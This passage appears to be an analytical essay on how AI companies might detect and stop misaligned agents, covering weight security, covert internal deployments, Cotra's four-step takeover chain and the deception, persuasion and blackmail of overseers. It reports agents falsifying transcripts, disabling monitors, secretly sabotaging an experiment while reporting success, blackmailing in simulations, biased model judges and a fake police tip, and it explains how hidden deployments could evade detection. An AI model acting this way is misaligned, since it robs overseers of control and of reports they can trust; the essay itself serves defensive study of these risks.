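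ASL-3 is less ambitious. Anthropic intended its more than 100 controls to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not aim to stop state programs that specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in the month it activated ASL-3. Before that, the exclusion had explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

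The exclusion matters more for AI agents than it may have seemed to in 2025. The attackers on Anthropic's list are all people or organizations, but an agent that helps maintain the servers running a model would have the kind of access that Anthropic uses to define a sophisticated insider. ASL-3's controls would still apply to that agent, and some might stop it. But a rating based on how well a company keeps out criminals doesn't measure how well the company would stop an agent already working inside its systems.

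The draft standard for Security Level 5 treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat. It says that defenses against states should help a great deal, but this first version has no measures designed specifically for such a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's policy for catastrophic risks, keeps the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones in place. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's Security Level 4, the second-highest, but it does not promise to reach that level on its own. It argues that if careful companies stopped to improve their protections while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some force, but it means Anthropic may train such models without the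 level of security it thinks safety would require.

OpenAI announced stronger protection for weights in August, after it found that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions encryption, isolated test environments and restricted network access. Later that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new network controls designed to stop an intruder who compromised a single job or supporting service from using it to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI had also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent high-level permissions. These changes address what went wrong in July. OpenAI didn't publish enough about how it protects the weights themselves for an outsider to place it on RAND's scale.

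In July 2026, RAND extended its approach to the methods and design knowledge behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which proposes another five levels of protection and covers 44 kinds of attack. Someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation or learn it from a glance at a screen, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte file for months does nothing to stop this.

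### Cutting the network altogether

The strictest version of the data limit is to put the weights on a network with no outside connection. In 2025, Anthropic thought this might eventually become necessary. In May 2026, according to its *Previous goals*, it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might already exist.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and was doing its normal work in them to measure how much productivity it lost. It had given less attention to the physical security that an isolated network would also need. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but has not published its productivity measurements. The measurements could show whether a developer can keep its strongest models isolated without losing too much productivity, or will have to reserve isolation for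 a few risky tests.

Complete isolation would make it very hard to copy the weights out, but it would protect much less against a hidden copy running inside.

### Why hidden copies need no theft

Karnofsky's "fakery" is a rogue deployment of this kind, hidden behind an appearance of normal work. On Cold Takes, he adds that the AI systems might use the time this gives them to recruit people or send money to outside accounts, then buy their own servers. A hidden deployment could be permanent, or the AI systems could use it to prepare an escape.

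Running hidden copies inside the developer's systems avoids the hardest parts of stealing the weights. The weights and the hardware to run them are already there, and the developer pays for the electricity. A limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because the weights stay inside. If the hidden copies later tried to send the weights out, they could wait the 100 days the transfer would take, provided they had already disabled the monitoring that would detect it.

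They would still need to use computing power without anyone noticing. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips and the hidden deployment uses 0.1% of them. Those 100 chips, if they are the size in the earlier example, could hold seven complete copies of the trillion-parameter model. Each copy can serve many agents at once, so the seven might support hundreds. A datacenter's normal use can easily vary by more than 0.1%, so a manager looking only at total usage would probably see nothing strange. To find the deployment, the company would have to match every chip in use with an approved job.

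In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained access that let them use its models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which had been available through that access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and no one had taken weights or breached its main networks. The case is only a partial parallel to agents running a secret copy, because the contractors were people using the company's normal service. But it shows that unauthorized use can last for weeks even when nobody steals the weights, and that a company that responds quickly can still depend on outsiders to detect the problem.

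Some of OpenAI's agents have come closer to running hidden deployments, apparently without trying to hide. During ordinary engineering work, they started new deployments that had no monitoring. A model trying to set up a hidden deployment could easily start with such a lapse in coverage, and it would have an innocent explanation if someone found it.

A complete inventory of what is running would be a better defense than another check at the network's edge. Control Room requires an identifier only for research jobs that use OpenAI's normal system for running models. Anthropic is working on what it calls inference verification. It built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, and it now attaches digital signatures to the text that its models send and receive inside the company. So far, this has caught one rare and harmless fault. It should make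 it harder to replace an approved model unnoticed, but a hidden copy that communicated only with other hidden copies might never produce output that the system checks.

### From a covert deployment to control of the company

In late August 2026, days after publishing the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Cotra wrote an essay about what it might lead to, speaking for herself and not for her employer or the other investigators. The essay describes a sequence of events that begins inside an AI company.

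First, agents set up a hidden deployment that keeps running after their original tasks end. They weaken the security and monitoring that might reveal it. They bring newer, more capable models into the group and try to make sure those models share its interests, and the newer models then strengthen the hidden deployment. The company still believes that its models are working for it, so it hands over more and more of its work. Eventually the group controls the company's operations and the development of future AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend so heavily on these systems that the group can seize power outside the company too.

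| Link in the chain | Defenses that could break it | What those defenses require |
|---|---|---|
| Agents establish a covert deployment | Narrow permissions to start jobs; command interception at the launch; a search for unapproved jobs | A complete inventory that agents cannot change |
| The deployment compromises monitoring | Command interception for changes to monitors; audits of a separate record | Reviewers and records outside the deployment's reach |
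| It draws in newer models | Sandboxes around new models; audits of their training data and code | No contact between the new model and the hidden group during training and testing |
| It gains control of the company | Limits on the authority of agents; people who can stop the work | Trustworthy evidence about what the agents have been doing |

The first step is the best place to stop the sequence, since all the defenses may still be working and the agents have only the permissions the company gave them. The agents have to start a job, keep it running and hide it from the people who pay for the computers. Command interception or an inventory might detect any of these actions.

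The third link depends on whether the old models can influence the new ones. In its risk reports, Anthropic considers whether they might insert hidden weaknesses into code to benefit later models or corrupt the data those models learn from. A sandbox wouldn't help if the new model had already learned from corrupted data, so reviewers would have to check what goes into training as well as how the finished model behaves. If agents wrote most of the code and prepared most of the data, reviewers would have an enormous amount to check, and the company would probably ask other agents to do it.

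The four defenses offer little against the last link. If executives choose to let agents run more of the company, a command interceptor will treat those agents' actions as approved. People would have to notice that the evidence behind the decision was false.

### When the defenses are part of the target

The second link is especially dangerous because command interception, audit sampling and the permission systems all run on the developer's computers. A group that controls those computers might change the data the monitors receive, give itself new permissions or connect a sandbox that was supposed to be closed. One failed defense could therefore cause all the others to fail. An agent outside the company that breaks into a website, by contrast, has no effect on the developer's monitors.

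A hidden deployment is harder to detect if it can disable the monitoring that would reveal it. Suppose investigators have a 2% chance of finding the deployment each day. If that chance stays the same, they have about an 87% chance of finding it within 100 days. But if the deployment disables the relevant monitoring after ten days, their chance of ever finding it by this method is only 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Extra monitoring is therefore much more useful during those first ten days than afterwards, and by the time a slow audit begins, there may be no reliable records left.

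AI companies are also giving models more security work. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, particularly for less sensitive files. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending the company against other models. But if the defending models belonged to the hidden group or could be persuaded to help it, the company would have given that group control of its most important defenses.

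Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems used widely inside a company could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. It recommends that once AI can automate large-scale research, developers carefully consider whether models have manipulated much of that evidence. This is sensible, but a developer that follows it will need some evidence that models had no way to alter.

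The company could get such evidence by keeping a separate set of records on machines that agents cannot alter, then comparing them with the normal logs. These records would need separate accounts and administrators as well as separate storage, because a second log adds almost no evidence if the same compromised account can edit it. The company could also check its datacenters' electricity consumption and chip use against the jobs it has approved. An outside assessor could repeat some of these comparisons. A hidden group would have to falsify all the sources consistently to stay undetected.

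Anthropic is building something closer to a single central system. By January 1, 2027, it aims to move toward "eyes on everything", with records of all its critical AI development activities and models that search them for misconduct by people or AI. In mid-August, its after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models. Broader coverage should make a covert deployment much harder to establish. It would also make the central system an obvious target, so controlling who can change its records is as important as covering more activities.

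### Cotra's six-month judgment

Cotra wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover by then or claim that agents would necessarily try to establish such a deployment. But she thought another increase in cooperation, deception and ambition like the one she had just investigated could motivate them to try very hard.

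Cotra's main reason was the speed of change. Six months earlier, the publicly known cases of cheating typically involved a single agent changing a test or opening an answer file. She felt that the July attack was more than halfway from those cases to a full takeover. She was expressing her alarm with that figure, and no one can check it because there is no agreed scale.

Some readers questioned whether the attack revealed an ambition for power, since the agents might have used communication and deception only because these helped with a difficult task. This objection matters for predicting whether agents will build a secret deployment, because most tasks end and give an agent no reason to continue afterwards. It is less reassuring about their abilities. Cotra acknowledged that the July agents did little to hide from people or plan for the long term, but thought they could easily have done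 so if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

Others pointed to OpenAI's weak precautions and asked why it had not disconnected the tests from the internet. Closed test environments and live monitoring would make a company harder to attack. Disconnecting the tests would prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would leave open the route Cotra fears, which goes through computers inside the company, where agents need many connections to do useful work.

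Another weakness is that Cotra didn't specify which defenses the agents would have to overcome. Agents might be able to hide a deployment from OpenAI as it was in July 2026 but not as it was in February 2027, after all the changes in between. The Astra models' success on AISI's hardened network in December makes her judgment about technical ability more plausible. But nobody was responding to alarms on that network, and taking control of a network for a day is easier than staying hidden in one for months while its owners are looking.

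A developer could test the forecast more directly by asking agents to set up a harmless hidden deployment in a realistic copy of its infrastructure, without telling the security team when the exercise would start, and measuring how long the deployment survived. OpenAI already does something similar when it uses models to attack its own security boundaries. If the team found every deployment within hours, Cotra's first link would look much less likely. If a deployment survived for weeks, that would strongly support her view, and the developer would learn this before an agent had tried it for real.

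Cotra also worried that there might be no second clear warning. Agents that learned to hide from people would leave less evidence than the July agents did, and a company that found evidence might be tempted to play it down. Her sequence therefore depends heavily on what the people in charge believe about their models.

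## Deceiving and pressuring overseers

An AI company's leaders learn what its agents are doing from the agents' work, from records and from what the agents tell them. In the 2022 stories, AI systems corrupt all of these. Alex turns in work that looks better than it is, could show the staff invented logs, and flatters or eventually threatens the people who score it. Each tactic needs a different defense. Financial auditors face similar problems. A bank statement can expose a forged invoice, but only someone who knows the business can tell that a valuation is too high, and neither helps if the manager has won over the auditor.

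### Work that looks better than it is

Agents already hand in faked work. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety says his team first noticed this in freelance projects, where an agent asked for a 3D rendering might fake one with an image generator. The Center's new benchmark, CheatBench, measures how often models take such shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating probability, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Grok's was 78%. A year earlier, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects acceptably, and Mazeika recalls the output as garbage. The best models now complete about a fifth acceptably, so a client can no longer assume that an agent's work is bad.

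Most of the four defenses do little here because the agent edits files it is allowed to edit, stays inside its sandbox and uses only the permissions it has. An audit can help, but only if the reviewer can judge the work. This ability is *r* in the sampling formula, and extra reading can't make up for a low *r*. Reviewers who can recognize only a tenth of the bad work will miss the rest even if they read everything.

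People tend to underrate harms that appear late or affect many people slightly, so Cotra worries more about work with such faults than about work that is easy to judge, such as a program that either runs or crashes. In one of her examples, Alex makes Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day but more vulnerable to rare shortages. Suppose the change saves $1 million a year but adds a 2% yearly chance of a shortage that costs $100 million. On average, Magma loses $1 million a year. But there is a 90% chance of no shortage in five years, in which case evaluators who look only at results would reward Alex throughout.

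### False records

Whether an agent ran a command is a matter of fact, and a machine the agent can't alter can record it. The defenses could therefore be much stronger against false records than against bad work.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed the risks from agents that AI developers use internally, including how often these agents hide what they do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* classifies 25 of them as involving both overreach and deception, and counts any step to avoid detection or conceal an action as deception. In five, the agent took steps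 that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

These are counts of known cases, so they don't measure how often agents deceive people. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may largely reflect how much each company publishes. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose, and the most successful deceptions would be missing from the list because nobody discovered them.

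The finding about monitors and logs also dates from before the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified results in their own transcripts, and in October two of its coding agents interfered with their monitoring. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), David Rein of METR still considers current systems relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, because the recent incidents left so much evidence behind. He advises developers not to count on this, but to treat an agent's transcript, reasoning and other output as untrusted, and to protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. The display matters because an accurate log doesn't help if the agent can change what the reviewer sees.

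The machine that carries out an agent's command should write the record of it, so that a reviewer can check the agent's own summary against it. That summary can be false. In a simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had objected to an experiment. In one run, it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. When the fictional project leader asked directly whether the experiment had used the approved version, the model admitted what it had done. Comparing the version that ran with the approved one would have revealed the change without relying on the model's answer.

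Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and did so covertly in 11. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that would provoke misconduct, and in 12 of the runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, and most of them sometimes stopped or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

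### When overseers no longer understand the work

Later in Cotra's story, Alex could combine bad work with false records, because Magma's staff can judge it only by crude results and it could invent any logs they ask for. The datacenter sends them software, chip designs, financial transactions and emails, but they can't assess individual decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make. Cotra adds that inventing logs seems more plausible given that Alex would have written almost all of the datacenter's code and designed almost all of its hardware.

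A separate record would protect Magma only if people had built it before Alex took over the engineering and had kept Alex away from it since. Magma could keep a small recording system that agents never modify and that is simple enough for people to inspect completely. The system would become awkward to maintain as the rest of the datacenter changed, and Magma would face constant pressure to let Alex improve it.

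Accurate records would not restore the staff's understanding, either. The viewer from 1700 in Cotra's comparison cannot follow the film, even though nobody has faked it. Magma would need reviewers that could keep up with Alex, and the only candidates are other models.

### How far model reviewers extend human judgment

Models can read more transcripts than people can. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an automated audit of Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that gave them an incentive to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often because they were overeager to play a role or reach a goal. A person who read 100 transcripts would find about two or three cases, while an automated audit can collect enough for researchers to compare the circumstances and look for causes.

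It is harder to say whether a model can judge work that no person understands. The answer depends largely on its verdict, because people can check a reported problem more easily than a report that there are none. If a model reports that an agent invented a test result, it can point to the relevant place in the record, and a person can often confirm in minutes what would have taken days to find. If it reports that a million transcripts contain nothing wrong, it can't point to any one passage that would confirm this.

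A company can have people independently judge a random sample of the same transcripts. If they check 300 verdicts and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the reviewer is wrong less than about 1% of the time. But people can do this only for work they understand, and a random check may miss a fault that appears only with certain subjects. If such a subject comes up in one of every thousand transcripts, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including it.

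Lynch and colleagues found a fault of this kind in Claude models. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would have helped with mass surveillance. Other models then judged whether Sonnet had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always "no", but the researchers told the judges that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse. Each model made 90 judgments. Five Claude models gave the wrong answer 62% to 86% of the time, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers.

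The Claude judges generally understood the transcripts. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that Sonnet had refused, then gave the answer that would protect the refusal.

A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the errors to between 7% and 23%. Under that definition, four of the five Claude judges often gave no usable answer, usually because they declined to judge. This is much better than an error, since the company can see it and pass the case to a person.

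The judges were defending a model that had refused to do harm, and many people would sympathize with them. But a company can't base its monitoring on verdicts that depend on what the reviewer wants to happen next. The same tendency would be dangerous if a reviewer wanted an agent to keep its access or avoid retraining.

Reviewers from another developer would have done better in this experiment, but they may not be more reliable in general. Lynch and colleagues chose subjects that matter to Claude, and other models may have sensitive subjects of their own. A company could combine reviewers from several developers, not tell them the consequences of their verdicts, and let any of them decline to judge a case. Using the same model as both agent and reviewer would help least, since an excuse that convinced the agent is likely to convince the reviewer too. Something similar happened when GPT-5.6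 Sol helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and often adopted the agents' point of view.

In a footnote, Cotra suggests that models almost as intelligent as Alex, if they existed, might supervise it better than people could. She thinks turning this into a workable strategy would be far from straightforward, and that it is very unclear how much time developers would have before models became too capable to control easily.

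The evidence that reviewers use is also getting weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitors that read a model's reasoning are less reliable with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar decline in several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Reviewers will therefore have to rely more on actions and results, which makes trustworthy records of both more important.

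### Persuasion

An agent can also influence its overseers without doing bad work or falsifying records. In Cotra's story, Alex might make itself seem kinder, more hardworking or more deserving of sympathy. Command interception has no obvious command to block here, because talking to people is part of an agent's job.

Even a plain lie to an outsider may involve only permitted actions. In an evaluation that Anthropic described in October, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create example interactions with web pages and carry them out. It found a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police an invented tip. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that the tip never reached the investigation because it ended up as spam. Anthropic then restricted internet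 access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

The best evidence on how well models persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June. It includes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

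The AI models did better than every group of human persuaders, even though most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
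| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had raised money professionally increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

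The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

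These results do not transfer directly to an AI company. The participants were strangers discussing public policy for pay, and the researchers had told the models to persuade them. An engineer who reviews an agent's request knows that it comes from an AI and can check the facts. Still, the study gives a company little reason to trust its staff to notice when an agent is misleading them. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to have agents ask for permission in a short, fixed form while reviewers look up the evidence separately. An agent could still be persuasive in that form, because the AI in the study was as persuasive as the coached debaters even when it had to write like them. For important decisions, the company could have a reviewer who has never talked to the agent work from records the agent didn't write.

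Persuasion also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but it matters less when an agent wants a single approval, because the effect only has to last until the overseer gives it.

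### Threats

The target of a threat knows about it, unlike the target of deception. Whether anyone else finds out depends on the target, and blackmail works because the target has a reason to keep quiet.

In a simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, agents at fictional companies had access to email and learned that they might be replaced. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in normal use. The natural defense is to limit an agent's permissions, because an agent that can't read private messages will find it harder to learn anything damaging. A company should also assure employees that they can report a threat without being punished for what the agent found out.

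Agents have also pressured real people. Lynch and colleagues recount that after a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Months later, an agent in AISI's tests used invented identities to pressure another maintainer, who refused. Neither maintainer worked for an AI company, so neither had an AI company's defenses. Publishing a post or comment is an ordinary action, so a command interceptor would have to read the text and identify its purpose to block it.

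Such defenses don't help once Alex can take people hostage, because it no longer needs to hide its actions from anyone who might stop it.

### Cotra's argument about patience

If Magma catches a model in serious misconduct, its natural response is to penalize the behavior in training, search for similar cases and penalize those too. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the misconduct that people can detect, but also to teach Alex to avoid only what people might later discover and punish.

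A simple calculation shows why. Suppose misconduct brings an extra reward *G* if nobody catches it and a penalty *P* if somebody does, and that the chance of a catch is *q*. Misconduct then pays on average if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qP*, which means *q* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, an AI can expect to gain from misconduct whenever its chance of being caught is below 10%. If the penalty is 99 times the gain, that threshold falls to 1%. Larger penalties prevent more misconduct, but what remains is increasingly the kind that overseers are unlikely to notice. A successful takeover would carry almost no risk of a penalty, because afterwards nobody could impose one.

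The calculation assumes that the model weighs rewards this way. Training might instead make it less inclined to misbehave at all, and some evidence fits that possibility. By May 2026, several later Claude models no longer attempted blackmail in the original simulation. In another simulation, based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

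However, a model that is waiting for a chance to misbehave could produce the same numbers. Anthropic cautioned that models might have known about the blackmail test in advance. Cotra predicted this difficulty in 2022, arguing that if researchers keep training out bad behavior and eventually stop finding any, optimists and pessimists can both claim they were right. Mazeika thinks training may already be teaching models to evade monitors, since that can be the most efficient way to earn a reward.

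### What else a company can do with a catch

The main reply to Cotra's argument is that a company can stop the model, investigate and, if necessary, withdraw it instead of penalizing it. A model that never runs again can't apply what it learned from being caught. Cotra's argument assumes that the company, Magma, takes only the obvious precautions and keeps training the same model.

A catch is also valuable evidence, and penalizing the behavior can waste it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is secretly working against it. A hostile model would do a certain suspicious thing in one run out of 100, and a well-meaning model would do it by mistake in one out of 1,000. If the company sees it in a single run, the chance that the model is hostile rises to

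(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 53%

If training then stops both kinds of model from doing it, the company can't tell from a year without another case whether the training changed the model's aims.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies record all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behavior, and whether the planned fix addresses that cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff, and search the training data. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without one, a company that withdraws a model might train its successor the same way and get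 the same behavior.

OpenAI has done some of this. It ended all use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but let its long-running model back into limited use after more training and monitoring. Although this was more careful than anything Magma does, it doesn't show whether the long-running model learned to respect limits or only to avoid the failures OpenAI had found.

Stopping also has to be quick. When a training run escaped on September 20, OpenAI's monitors caught it within minutes, but according to OpenAI's account, which Rein links to, the run did not end until two and a half hours after a person began to review it. Even with Control Room, the company's central switch, someone has to decide to stop.

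That decision is hardest when competitors are close behind. Cotra recognized that Magma could shut Alex down but thought this might be extremely costly, because another company might soon deploy a similar or more dangerous system. A company that stops using its model is certain to lose income, even though the evidence for stopping may be ambiguous. Cotra expected strong pressure to interpret such evidence optimistically, especially if the model was delivering great benefits. A company can resist some of that pressure by deciding beforehand which discoveries will require it to stop, and by letting people who don't depend on the model's success judge whether it has made such a discovery.

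Competition can also weaken the reviewers' evidence. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by a new design in Astra. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

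A policy of stopping every time a company catches an agent in serious misconduct would also need common rules. The companies that monitor their agents most thoroughly would catch the most misconduct and have to stop most often, putting them at a disadvantage to rivals that hardly monitor theirs. If every developer had to monitor its agents to the same standard and report what it found, a company would gain much less from lax monitoring.

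## Steps that need no break-in

Common rules on monitoring would cover only companies that run agents, and only conduct that counts as misconduct. Large parts of the 2022 stories fall outside those limits, because in them people give AI systems power on purpose, help them from outside any AI company, or run them on computers where none of the four defenses exists.

### Authority that people grant

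Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. In the main version of his story, on Cold Takes, the first developer's AI copies invent trading strategies and new technologies and look for ways to run more copies. Companies later let AI systems take part in high-level decisions and operate large numbers of cars and robots, and some systems may operate military drones and aircraft. Systems that already control such equipment could defend territory without first capturing weapons, or they could make a deal with a government for help defending it.

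Command interception compares an action with what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a company authorizes an agent to buy computing equipment, and the agent orders chips that it intends for a hidden group of agents. The supplier is real, the price is fair and the order is within budget, so a reviewer would have no reason to refuse without knowing what the chips are for. The sandbox wouldn't block the order because the company has connected the agent to the supplier, and an audit would find an ordinary purchase.

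The company therefore has to limit the authority itself. It could cap spending, require a person's signature for certain purchases and let permissions expire unless somebody renews them. The spending cap has to apply to all agents together, because 1,000 agents that can each spend $50,000 a month can spend $50 million a month in total.

Taking authority back may be harder than limiting it. Karnofsky points out that people could shut down the AI systems they noticed helping an "AI headquarters", but would then struggle to get any value out of their own servers and AI-run robots, while the headquarters kept using its own. A company that can no longer operate without its agents has the right to switch them off, but may not be able to do so and stay in business. A company could preserve that option by regularly running its essential operations without the agents, which would cost money every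 time and bring no visible benefit in an ordinary year.

AI research is probably where this kind of delegation has gone furthest. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a more demanding threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic recommends that, at that point, developers restrict even their chief executive's ability to bypass the rules on internal use. The recommendation is aimed at people who might misuse a model, but a similar rule could also stop an executive from giving agents more authority just because the last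 quarter went well.

### People who act for an AI

In Karnofsky's account, AI systems could reward human allies with valuable inventions and instructions for making money, then ask them to rent servers and acquire property. The AI systems might also use threats to get a political leader, or the head of a company that runs many AI systems, to cooperate. An AI system could also rent servers without an ally, because customers usually don't have to appear in person. It could impersonate a customer, sign the contract digitally and pay by bank transfer.

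Many helpers would not have to know whom they were working for. Someone who rents servers for a client, or forwards a payment, does nothing an AI company would see, and may do nothing illegal. The experiments in which models out-argued expert persuaders make recruitment somewhat more plausible. But persuading someone to make a small donation or change an opinion is much easier than persuading them to work in secret for months, and the changes of opinion mostly faded. Regular pay would probably keep a helper working more reliably than persuasion would.

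Allies can supply money and buildings more easily than the model. If they subscribe to a developer's public service, the copies run on that developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and close the account. To run copies that nobody can shut down, allies need the weights. As long as every suitable model is closed, protecting the weights makes this harder, though it doesn't prevent the recruiting. Once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, an ally can download them.

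Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and ask where the money comes from, as banks do. These checks would work better against an invented customer than against a real person who believes they are renting for a trading firm.

### Dry tinder and open weights

Karnofsky's "dry tinder" version begins in a world that deliberately uses only a tiny part of its computing power for human-level AI. He considers this in many ways more dangerous than a world full of AI systems, because an AI that got loose would have little competition for servers. Anyone who can buy or rent a lot of computing power can run many copies. The copies earn money and do research, which lets them run more copies, and so on.

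After the first break-in, an outsider might see only a group of people using rented servers for quantitative finance. Even the best-defended AI company could make no mistakes and still have no influence on this activity.

Even the first break-in is unnecessary when a model's weights are open. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. So when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the world has roughly four months to prepare before anyone with enough hardware can run a similar model. The estimate describes models in general, so the delay may be longer or shorter for a particular skill such as hacking. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, including to remove its restraints.

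A few careless operators can account for most of the danger. Suppose 50 organizations run models capable of starting such a process, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of letting it happen. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If 45 of them adopt defenses that cut their risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 14%. Most of that comes from the other five, so even eliminating the risk at the 45 would only lower the total to about 10%.

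However, the world of 2026 doesn't look much like the careful world Karnofsky describes. AI companies compete for chips, and many AI systems are already running, so an escaped system would find fewer idle machines and more rivals, some more capable than itself. His argument also assumes a system that can do anything a person can do from a computer, and no open-weight model has been shown to have that ability. The image fits a future in which governments or companies have held AI back but left the computers in place.

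### Whether developers will pay for the defenses

A developer that has the defenses must still keep them on when they slow its work. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays in its frontier research, Help Net Security reported.

Anthropic once had a firm rule for this situation. Its earlier policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a model reached a certain threshold, Anthropic pledged to stop training it unless it could be certain the model would be safe. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

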